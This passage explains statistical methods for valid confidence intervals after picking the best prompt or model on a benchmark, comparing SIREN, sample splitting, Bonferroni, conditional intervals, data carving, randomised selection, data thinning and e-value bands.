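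The developer doesn't have to rerun any models. In a test with 500 items, the calculation was about 38 times as fast as repeatedly resampling the items and redoing all the splits. Using five splits instead of one narrowed the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by another 4%. The variance formula for a clear leader predicts almost exactly these reductions.

The proof that the interval works in large samples treats the shortlist as fixed. The interval therefore doesn't include uncertainty from the tuner's search, which might have produced a different shortlist with different development items.

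### Near ties

The proof also requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, which rules out hard selection unless one candidate is clearly ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement with two simulated candidates, 500 items and five splits. They judged each method's interval against the average accuracy that method would produce on new data.

With hard selection, the nominal 95% interval had 93.6% coverage when the candidates were equal. Coverage fell to 89.8% when the better one led by roughly 4 to 5 points, and recovered for larger leads. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% throughout.

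Hard selection fails when the best candidate has a moderate lead, because a few items can change the winner and make the estimate jump. The bootstrap treats each winner as fixed, so it leaves out this variation and underestimates the standard deviation by up to about 15%. When the candidates are equally good, a change of winner doesn't matter, and when one has a large lead, the winner rarely changes.

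A clean single split doesn't have this problem, because its interval is for whichever candidate won. The difficulty comes from averaging over several winners.

### A comparison with two targets

Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with three other methods on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the mean difference from a common reference value for 44 combinations of model and search budget, using the mathematics questions and random search as the tuner. It also shows a later analysis of all 176 combinations, covering both subjects and both tuners, that compared each method with its own target.

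| Method | Mean difference from common reference, mathematics with random search (points) | Mean error against own target, all combinations (points) | Mean absolute error against own target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the items that chose it | +3.06 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Winner's held-out score from one split | +1.48 | −0.66 | 1.28 |
| Average of ten splits, hard selection | +2.25 | −0.44 | 0.56 |
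| SIREN | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.24 |

The common reference for the first column of results is SIREN's own soft rule, applied to the same scores with 100,000 random splits instead of ten. SIREN's −0.01 therefore mainly shows that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000. It doesn't show how close either answer is to accuracy on new questions. The apparent bias of a clean split is also measured against this reference, not against accuracy on new questions.

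The soft rule is also far from picking the best prompt. These experiments used a temperature of 1 and measured scores from 0 to 1, so two prompts that score 30% and 35% get weights of about 49% and 51%. The weighted average is then almost the same as the plain average of the shortlist. If the scores of ten prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points, softmax weighting gives an average only about 0.25 points above the plain average, while the best prompt is typically more than 7 points above it.

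With random search and the smallest budget, Qwen2.5-7B's best prompt scored 32.4% on all the mathematics questions. When Zhang and colleagues chose the prompt on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, it scored 30.4%, about five standard errors above the reference value of 21.3%. The winner's curse can't explain this gap, because the test questions played no part in choosing the prompt. The reference value is much lower because it includes the weak prompts on the shortlist.

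The ten-split average with hard selection helps separate the two effects. Each of its scores comes from items that were not used to choose the prompt, so it has no winner's curse, and its difference of +2.25 points estimates the gap between the hard and soft targets. That leaves about 0.8 of the 3.06 points for the winner's curse, though part of that may be a real benefit of choosing with all the items instead of half.

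The choice of target also affects whether tuning seems to help. On these 44 combinations, the winner's score matched the reference on whether tuning beat the default prompt only 21 times, while SIREN matched it 42 times. Where the winner's score differed from the reference, some of its verdicts may still be correct for a developer who would use the winning prompt.

Judging each method against its own target removes this mismatch, and SIREN's advantage over the winner's score disappears. The mean absolute error is 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the winner's score, and each leads to the right verdict about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. But this second analysis can't measure the winner's curse either, because it treats the observed questions as the whole population and draws new samples from them. The prompt with the highest observed score is then the best one by definition, and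 any luck in its score counts as ability.

The same assumption puts the single split at a disadvantage, because a winner's held-out score tends to be lower than its score on the full set. This happened when Xu and colleagues split real leaderboards in half. The single split's error of −0.66 points therefore isn't evidence that it would underestimate accuracy on new questions.

Simulations with equally good prompts provide a fairer test, because hard and soft selection then have the same target and the true accuracy is known. With 50 such prompts and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval had 49% coverage, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval. In a related simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems, one with 50 prompts to choose from and the other with three. The system with more prompts had the higher winning score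 94% of the time, but SIREN's intervals for the two systems overlapped in every trial.

These simulations show that SIREN avoids the winner's curse. A clean single split would avoid it too, with a wider interval.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, using one model on the law questions. They ran the tuner 20 times, using five outer folds and four random seeds. SIREN's estimate averaged 32.7%, while the same soft rule scored 32.0% on the outer test items and the tuner's chosen prompts scored 32.4%. These differences are small compared with the sampling error of about 1.4 points on 1,101 items. In a separate experiment with repeated tuning, the soft rule from one run scored 0.5 points below the average of the chosen prompts, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this result is too uncertain to treat the two targets as equivalent.

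Lowering the temperature would bring SIREN's target closer to the winner. At 0.1, the value used in the near-tie simulations, two prompts that score 5 points apart get weights of about 62% and 38%. At 0.01, the better prompt gets more than 99%, but the rule is then close to hard selection, so hard selection's coverage problem near ties is likely to return.

A high temperature can mislead even a team comparing tuners instead of prompts. Suppose one tuner produces one prompt with 50% accuracy and nine with 20%, while another produces ten with 25%. At a temperature of 1, SIREN would score the first tuner at about 24% and the second at 25%. But a team that releases only its best prompt should prefer the first tuner, whose best prompt is twice as accurate.

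## Intervals that use all the items for selection and inference

A developer who has run every candidate on every item has no unused items to hold out. If the items played no part in training, the developer can still compute a valid interval for the winner from the same scores used to select it. One approach is to make the interval wide enough to be valid however the winner was chosen. Another is to work out how selection distorts the winner's score and correct for that. Neither approach corrects for contamination, but both give intervals with proven coverage, whereas the bootstrap correction for leaderboards shifts a score without providing such an interval.

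### Widening every candidate's interval

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ equally among $N$ candidates. It replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with $z_{1-\alpha/(2N)}$, the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2N)$. For twenty candidates the multiplier is 3.02, which gives the earlier half-width of 6.2 points on 500 items, compared with 5.7 after splitting the items evenly.

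An even split multiplies the ordinary width by $\sqrt2$, so Bonferroni gives the narrower interval when

$$z_{1-\alpha/(2N)} < 1.96\sqrt2 = 2.77.$$

A standard normal draw exceeds 2.77 with probability 0.28%, so the condition is $2.5\%/N > 0.28\%$, which holds for up to about nine candidates. The comparison also depends on the share of items held out. With twenty candidates, the Bonferroni interval is narrower than the interval from any split that holds out less than 42% of the items.

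The Bonferroni interval can give a more informative lower limit than the split interval even when it is wider. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. On average, the Bonferroni interval runs from 67.6% to 80.0%, because it is centered on an inflated score of 73.8%, while the split interval runs from 64.3% to 75.7%. A buyer who mainly wants to know how bad the model might be would prefer the Bonferroni interval here. If one candidate leads clearly, the inflation and this advantage both disappear.

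The developer is also more likely to pick the better candidate when using all the items, as in the earlier example of two candidates whose accuracies differ by 2 points. With two candidates, the Bonferroni interval extends 4.6 points on either side, which makes it narrower than the interval from an even split.

The Bonferroni interval is wider than necessary when the candidates' errors are strongly correlated, because shared luck leaves fewer separate chances of a large error. A more precise method looks for the smallest multiplier $c$ that satisfies

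$$P\left(\max_k \frac{|\hat p_k-\theta_k|}{SE_k}\le c\right)\ge 0.95.$$

To find $c$, the developer estimates the correlations from the item-by-item results, simulates many sets of errors with those correlations, and records the largest error in each set. The 95th percentile of these maximums is $c$. For twenty candidates whose errors have a correlation of 0.7, $c$ is about 2.77. The interval then extends 5.7 points, the same as after an even split, and the crossover moves from nine candidates to about twenty. The coverage is now approximate because the developer has estimated the correlations.

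Berk and colleagues (2013) applied simultaneous intervals to linear regression. As Neufeld and colleagues explain, the quantity an analyst selects is random, but the list of quantities they could have selected is fixed, so simultaneous intervals can cover the whole list. That list can be long, since ten explanatory variables allow 1,023 models with 5,120 coefficients in total.

The method fails if the list of candidates is incomplete. Suppose a developer compared 200 equal candidates with independent errors but recorded only 20. The Bonferroni interval for 20 would contain the winner's accuracy about 78% of the time instead of 95%. An upper limit on the number of candidates is enough. For example, a developer who knows only that there were fewer than 1,000 can use an interval of 8.3 points on either side. But if the developer wrote new prompts after seeing earlier scores, the count must also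 include the prompts they would have written after seeing different scores, and few developers could say how many that is.

### Conditioning on the win

A conditional interval uses the fact that the winner's score had to be higher than the runner-up's. Suppose the candidates' errors are independent and normal, and the runner-up scored $\ell$. Given that the candidate won, its score follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below $\ell$ removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. If the candidate's true accuracy is $\theta$, the probability that the winning score is at most $y$ is

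$$F(y;\theta)=\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\theta}{SE}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell-\theta}{SE}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell-\theta}{SE}\right)}.$$

The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which this probability, at the observed score, lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. It has conditional coverage.

The next table gives the interval for a winner that scored 73.8% on 500 items, with a standard error of 2.05 points. The ordinary interval runs from 69.8% to 77.8%.

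| Lead over the runner-up (points) | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (one item) | below 0% to 75.9% |
| 1.0 | 58.1% to 77.5% |
| 2.0 | 65.6% to 77.8% |
| 4.0 | 68.9% to 77.8% |

The correction is small when the candidate leads by 4 points, because it would probably have won anyway. When it leads by 1 point, the interval can't exclude an accuracy of 60%. A candidate with that accuracy would almost never score above 72.8%, but when it did, it would reach 73.8% about 4% of the time. A narrow win therefore gives little information about how good the candidate is. Leads this small are normal among similar candidates, and the average lead among twenty equal ones is about 0.9 points.

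Correlated errors make the problem less severe. If every pair of candidates has correlation $\rho$, a lead of $d$ points has the same effect on the interval as a lead of $d/(1-\rho)$ points between independent candidates. At a correlation of 0.7, a 1-point lead is equivalent to a 3.3-point lead between independent candidates, and the interval extends 5.5 points below the score instead of 15.7. The developer needs item-by-item results to estimate the correlation.

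The formula also assumes that the developer selects the model with the highest score. If the developer would have accepted a slightly lower score from a cheaper model, the cut-off changes and they need a new calculation. Neufeld and colleagues describe deriving such formulas as time-consuming, because each selection rule needs its own derivation. Some statisticians limit the width by combining the conditional interval with a simultaneous one, but the result no longer controls conditional coverage exactly.

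### Data carving

Fithian, Sun and Taylor proposed data carving, which falls between splitting and full conditioning. The developer chooses the winner on one part of the items, as in a split, and then computes the interval from all the items, conditional on this candidate having won on the selection part.

Sample splitting discards the selection scores once the developer has chosen a winner, whereas data carving uses the information that remains in them. A candidate that led by 10 points would also have won with a lower score, so the size of its lead still contains information about its accuracy.

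Suppose the selection set is half of 500 items, the errors are independent, and the runner-up scored $\ell$ on that half. Let $\bar y$ be the winner's score on all 500 items. Given the win, its density is proportional to

$$\phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y-\theta}{SE}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y-\ell}{SE}\right).$$

The first factor is the ordinary bell curve. The second is the probability that a candidate with overall score $\bar y$ would have scored above $\ell$ on a random half of the items. Carving replaces the conditional interval's sharp cut-off with a gradual one, because the held-out half adds random variation that did not affect the choice.

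As a result, the interval can't become extremely wide. It extends between 4.0 points, when the winner led clearly, and 5.7 points, the figure for an even split. With twenty equal candidates and typical scores, it extends about 5.3 points. Carving therefore gives an interval only slightly narrower than splitting does when the top scores are close, but considerably narrower when the winner led clearly. Neufeld and colleagues point out that ready-made software for carving is scarce. The developer also has to follow a fixed selection rule.

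### Randomised selection

The gradual cut-off can also come from adding randomness to the choice itself. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, score the candidates on all the data and then draw the winner at random, with higher scores more likely to win. For a single winner, candidate $j$ with score $s_j$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_j/(\tau D)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/(\tau D)}},$$

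where $D$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness. These are softmax weights, as in SIREN. But SIREN averages the candidates' scores using the weights, whereas this method picks one candidate and gives an interval for that candidate's accuracy.

Setting $\tau=q/\ln N$ guarantees that the chosen candidate's observed score is, on average, at most $q$ standard deviations below the top score. With twenty candidates, $q=1$ and a score standard deviation of 2.05 points, a candidate 1 point behind the leader is about a quarter as likely to be chosen as the leader. The rule would select the top scorer roughly two thirds of the time.

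The developer wrote the random rule, so they know exactly how likely it was to pick this candidate at any score the candidate might have had. Multiplying the ordinary bell curve by that probability and rescaling gives the distribution of the score given that the candidate was picked. With twenty equal candidates and typical scores, the interval extends about 6 points on either side. That is close to the figure for an even split, even though the developer used all 500 items to choose the candidate.

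Bakshi and colleagues compared the method with three others in simulations that kept the top three of ten or twenty candidates. The data were normally distributed measurements, right-or-wrong outcomes, pairwise contests with draws, and estimates of how much each variable helps a prediction. All the methods reached 95% coverage on average over the possible winners. The randomised intervals were the shortest overall, and similar to or shorter than those from an even split. The table shows how much longer the ordinary conditional intervals were.

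| Simulated data | Candidates close together | Candidates well separated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal measurements | 453% longer | 99% longer |
| Right-or-wrong outcomes | 70% longer | 19% longer |
| Pairwise contests | 102% longer | 30% longer |
| Importance of variables | 254% longer | 134% longer |

They also checked conditional coverage with a candidate that had a true mean of zero but very noisy scores, so it could reach the top three only by luck. When it did, the randomised, split and ordinary conditional intervals still had the intended coverage. The fourth method, a simultaneous correction by Zrnic and Fithian that guarantees coverage only on average, had lower coverage than intended. When Neufeld and colleagues simulated dividing data into groups, randomised selection gave narrower intervals than splitting at equal selection quality.

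The comparison of selection quality is less clear. Bakshi and colleagues measure how far the chosen candidates' scores on the full data fall below the best scores there, and splitting does much worse by this measure. But the measure overstates the harm from splitting when candidates are close, because the top score on the full data is partly due to luck. If the candidates are equally good, splitting loses no true accuracy.

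The simulation with right-or-wrong outcomes also gave each candidate its own independent subjects, whereas candidates on a benchmark all answer the same items. The general theory allows correlated scores, so it should apply to a shared benchmark if the developer estimates the correlations well. A practical difficulty is that the developer has to release whichever candidate the draw picks. If they dislike the result and draw again, the interval is no longer valid.

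### When only p-values are available

A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose each candidate has a p-value for the hypothesis that it is no better than a fixed standard, and the developer reports the smallest. A 5% test that is valid conditional on which candidate won rejects the hypothesis for the winner only if its p-value is at most one twentieth of the runner-up's. The near-tie problem therefore recurs, because the test cannot reject the hypothesis when the two p-values are close.

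In *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, Perry and Witten (2026) add randomness to the p-values before selecting a candidate. At their default setting, an original p-value of 0.25% or less is then always enough for significance, however close the runner-up was. The simple version of the test requires independent p-values, so it doesn't apply to candidates tested on the same items. The version for dependent p-values requires knowing how they vary together.

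Their paper also covers selective publication of a single result. If a company publishes only when its p-value is at most 5%, a reader can restore a 5% error rate among published results by requiring a p-value of at most 0.25%, which is 5% of 5%. To make this correction, the reader has to know the company's rule for publishing.

### Dividing a score by adding noise

Sample splitting makes two independent scores from two sets of items. Data thinning makes them from one score. Suppose a score $Y$ is normal with mean $\theta$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. For a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$, the developer draws noise $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ and computes

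$$Y_{\text{sel}}=\varepsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y_{\text{inf}}=(1-\varepsilon)Y-\zeta.$$

The two parts add up to $Y$. Their covariance is zero because the shared score contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ and the noise subtracts the same amount, and since the parts are normal, they are therefore independent. The developer picks the candidate with the highest $Y_{\text{sel}}$ and bases the interval on $Y_{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$, which has mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, the interval extends 5.7 points, the same as after an even split.

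In *Data fission*, Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2023) split a normally distributed $Y$ into $f=Y+\tau Z$ and $g=Y-Z/\tau$, where $Z$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The parameter $\tau$ sets how much of the information goes to each part, and $\tau=1$ splits it evenly. Their broader method also allows the two parts to be dependent, as long as the analyst knows the distribution of $g$ given $f$.

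Thinning works even when each candidate has only one score, as in a published table, but the analyst must know the score's variance. For example, a score on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, has an ordinary standard error of 0.44 points but a clustered one of 1.34. If the analyst thins this score with $\varepsilon=1/2$ using the ordinary standard error, the two parts, which should be independent, have a correlation of about 0.8, and most of the winner's curse remains.

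The added noise also has to have the same correlations between candidates as the scores do. If the analyst adds uncorrelated noise to correlated scores, one candidate's inference part stays correlated with the other candidates' selection parts. Published tables rarely include the information needed to avoid this.

If suitable noise is added to the scores, the developer can choose among the noisy scores by any method, including judgement. But they can't read transcripts or look at the original scores before choosing, because those reveal what the noise was meant to hide. A split is more convenient in this respect, since the developer can study everything about the selection items.

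### Right-or-wrong items

Thinning the benchmark score relies on the average of many items being approximately normally distributed. Dharamshi and colleagues prove that a single right-or-wrong result cannot be thinned into independent parts that each carry information about the accuracy and together recover the result.

A right-or-wrong score cannot be the sum of two independent parts that both carry information. To carry information, each part must take at least two values, and if the parts are independent, every combination of those values can occur. The low-low, low-high and high-high combinations then give at least three different totals, but the score has only two possible values.

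A count of right answers can be thinned if it comes from more than one trial. For 500 independent items, thinning amounts to drawing some at random and counting the right answers among them. Drawing the same items for every candidate is sample splitting. If the developer draws different items for each candidate, one candidate's selection part can include items from another's inference part, so the selection and inference parts are no longer independent.

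Data fission can handle a single right-or-wrong result $X$ by flipping it with probability $p$. The developer chooses a candidate using the flipped results $f$ and then analyses the originals. For a candidate with accuracy $\theta$, Leiner and colleagues give the probability that an item was originally right as

$$P(X=1\mid f)=\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2f-1}}.$$

If a model's accuracy is 70% and each result is flipped with probability $p=0.2$, an item marked right after flipping was originally right 90% of the time, and an item marked wrong was originally right 37% of the time. Flipping about 13% of the results would divide the information evenly between selection and inference.

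This formula covers one candidate. When twenty candidates answer the same item, the other candidates' flipped results also provide information about the item's difficulty, and the choice of winner depends on those results. A valid interval would therefore require a model of how all the candidates' answers are related. Splitting the items is much simpler for a shared benchmark.

Developers sometimes have a model answer each item several times. They could use half of the attempts to choose a candidate and the other half to compute its score. This works for a fixed list of items, but neither this split nor extra attempts in general can remove the luck in which items were drawn.

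Suppose twenty candidates are equally accurate overall but have unrelated strengths, and each one's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 500 items. Every candidate answers every item ten times, and the one with the highest score on the first five attempts is selected. That score is about 2.9 points too high on average. The selected candidate's score on the other five attempts at the same items is still about 2.0 points too high.

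### E-value bands

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a method that lets the developer choose candidates in any way and report several of them. The method controls the false coverage rate, which is the average share of reported intervals that miss their targets. When the developer reports one winner, this rate is the probability that the winner's interval misses its target.

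The method uses e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If the developer reports $M$ of $N$ candidates and permits a false coverage rate of $\delta$, each reported interval consists of the accuracies whose e-values are below $N/(\delta M)$.

To see why this works, let $E_k$ be the e-value of candidate $k$'s true accuracy. The interval misses only if $E_k\ge N/(\delta M)$, so a miss, counted as 1, is never more than $\delta M E_k/N$. The share of misses among the reported candidates is therefore at most

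$$\frac1M\sum_{k\ \text{reported}}\frac{\delta M E_k}{N}\le\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}E_k,$$

and the right-hand side averages at most $\delta$. The number of reported candidates cancels, and adding the unreported ones can only increase the sum. The developer can therefore use any selection rule, even an unrecorded one, but still has to know $N$.

The bands cover a whole distribution, such as how often a model takes longer than any given time to respond. For right-or-wrong items, they reduce to an interval for accuracy with half-width

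$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/u)}{2n}},$$

where $u$ is the error rate that the method allows each candidate. The value of $u$ depends on $N$, $M$, $\delta$ and on how the developer converts p-values into e-values. A split has $u=\delta$ but fewer items. Farzaneh and Simeone show that their band is narrower than a split's when the share of items held out is below

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\ln(2/u)}.$$

For one winner among twenty and a 5% error rate, the best value of $u$ is about 0.01%, and the limit is 37%. On 500 items, an even split therefore gives a narrower interval than the e-value method, at 8.6 points compared with 10.0, and Bonferroni with the same type of bound gives 8.2. All three are wider than the earlier figures because this bound does not use the bell curve. With twenty candidates, the e-value method gives narrower intervals than Bonferroni only if the developer reports at least seventeen.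 In a simulation by Farzaneh and Simeone that reported 1,000 of 2,000 candidates, the e-value bands were about 20% narrower than Bonferroni's.

They also tested the method on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which turned questions into database queries. The 43 candidate settings differed in how random the answers were and in whether the model produced several drafts or revised its first one. Using 50 questions, they kept the 30 settings with the best average scores and computed bands for how often each setting would do badly. The e-value bands guaranteed better performance than the bands from splits that used 60%, 70% or 80% of the questions for selection.

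Those splits left only 20% to 40% of the questions for the bands. For 30 of 43 settings and a 10% error rate, the formula puts the limit at almost exactly 50%, so an even split would have given bands of about the same width. The experiment therefore doesn't show an advantage over splitting in general. On a similar task, with five of ten settings reported, the e-value bands missed 8.7% of the time and uncorrected bands missed 37%. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because results on a limited number of other questions stand in for the true distribution.

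### Comparing the methods

The table gives confidence interval half-widths for one winner among twenty equal candidates on 500 items, with independent errors unless noted. The e-value half-width uses the normal distribution so that it is comparable with the others. A developer who has already seen all the scores and chosen by judgement can use only the simultaneous and e-value methods, and only if they know how many candidates there could have been.

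| Method | Main assumptions | Coverage | Half-width (points) | Informal selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Untouched, independent held-out items | Conditional | 5.7 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | Complete list of candidates | Simultaneous | 6.2 | Yes, from the list |
| Simultaneous, using correlations | Complete list; well-estimated correlations | Simultaneous | 5.7 at a correlation of 0.7 | Yes, from the list |
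| Conditional interval | Near-normal scores; known selection rule | Conditional | About 4 with a clear lead; no limit near a tie | No |
| Data carving, half the items for selection | Near-normal scores; known selection rule | Conditional | 4.0 to 5.7 | No |
| Randomised selection | Near-normal scores; developer accepts the random draw | Conditional | About 6 | No |
| Thinning or fission of the benchmark score, even division | Near-normal scores; known variances and correlations | Conditional | 5.7 | Yes, using only the noisy scores |
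| E-value interval | Known number of candidates | False coverage rate | 8.0 | Yes, from the list |
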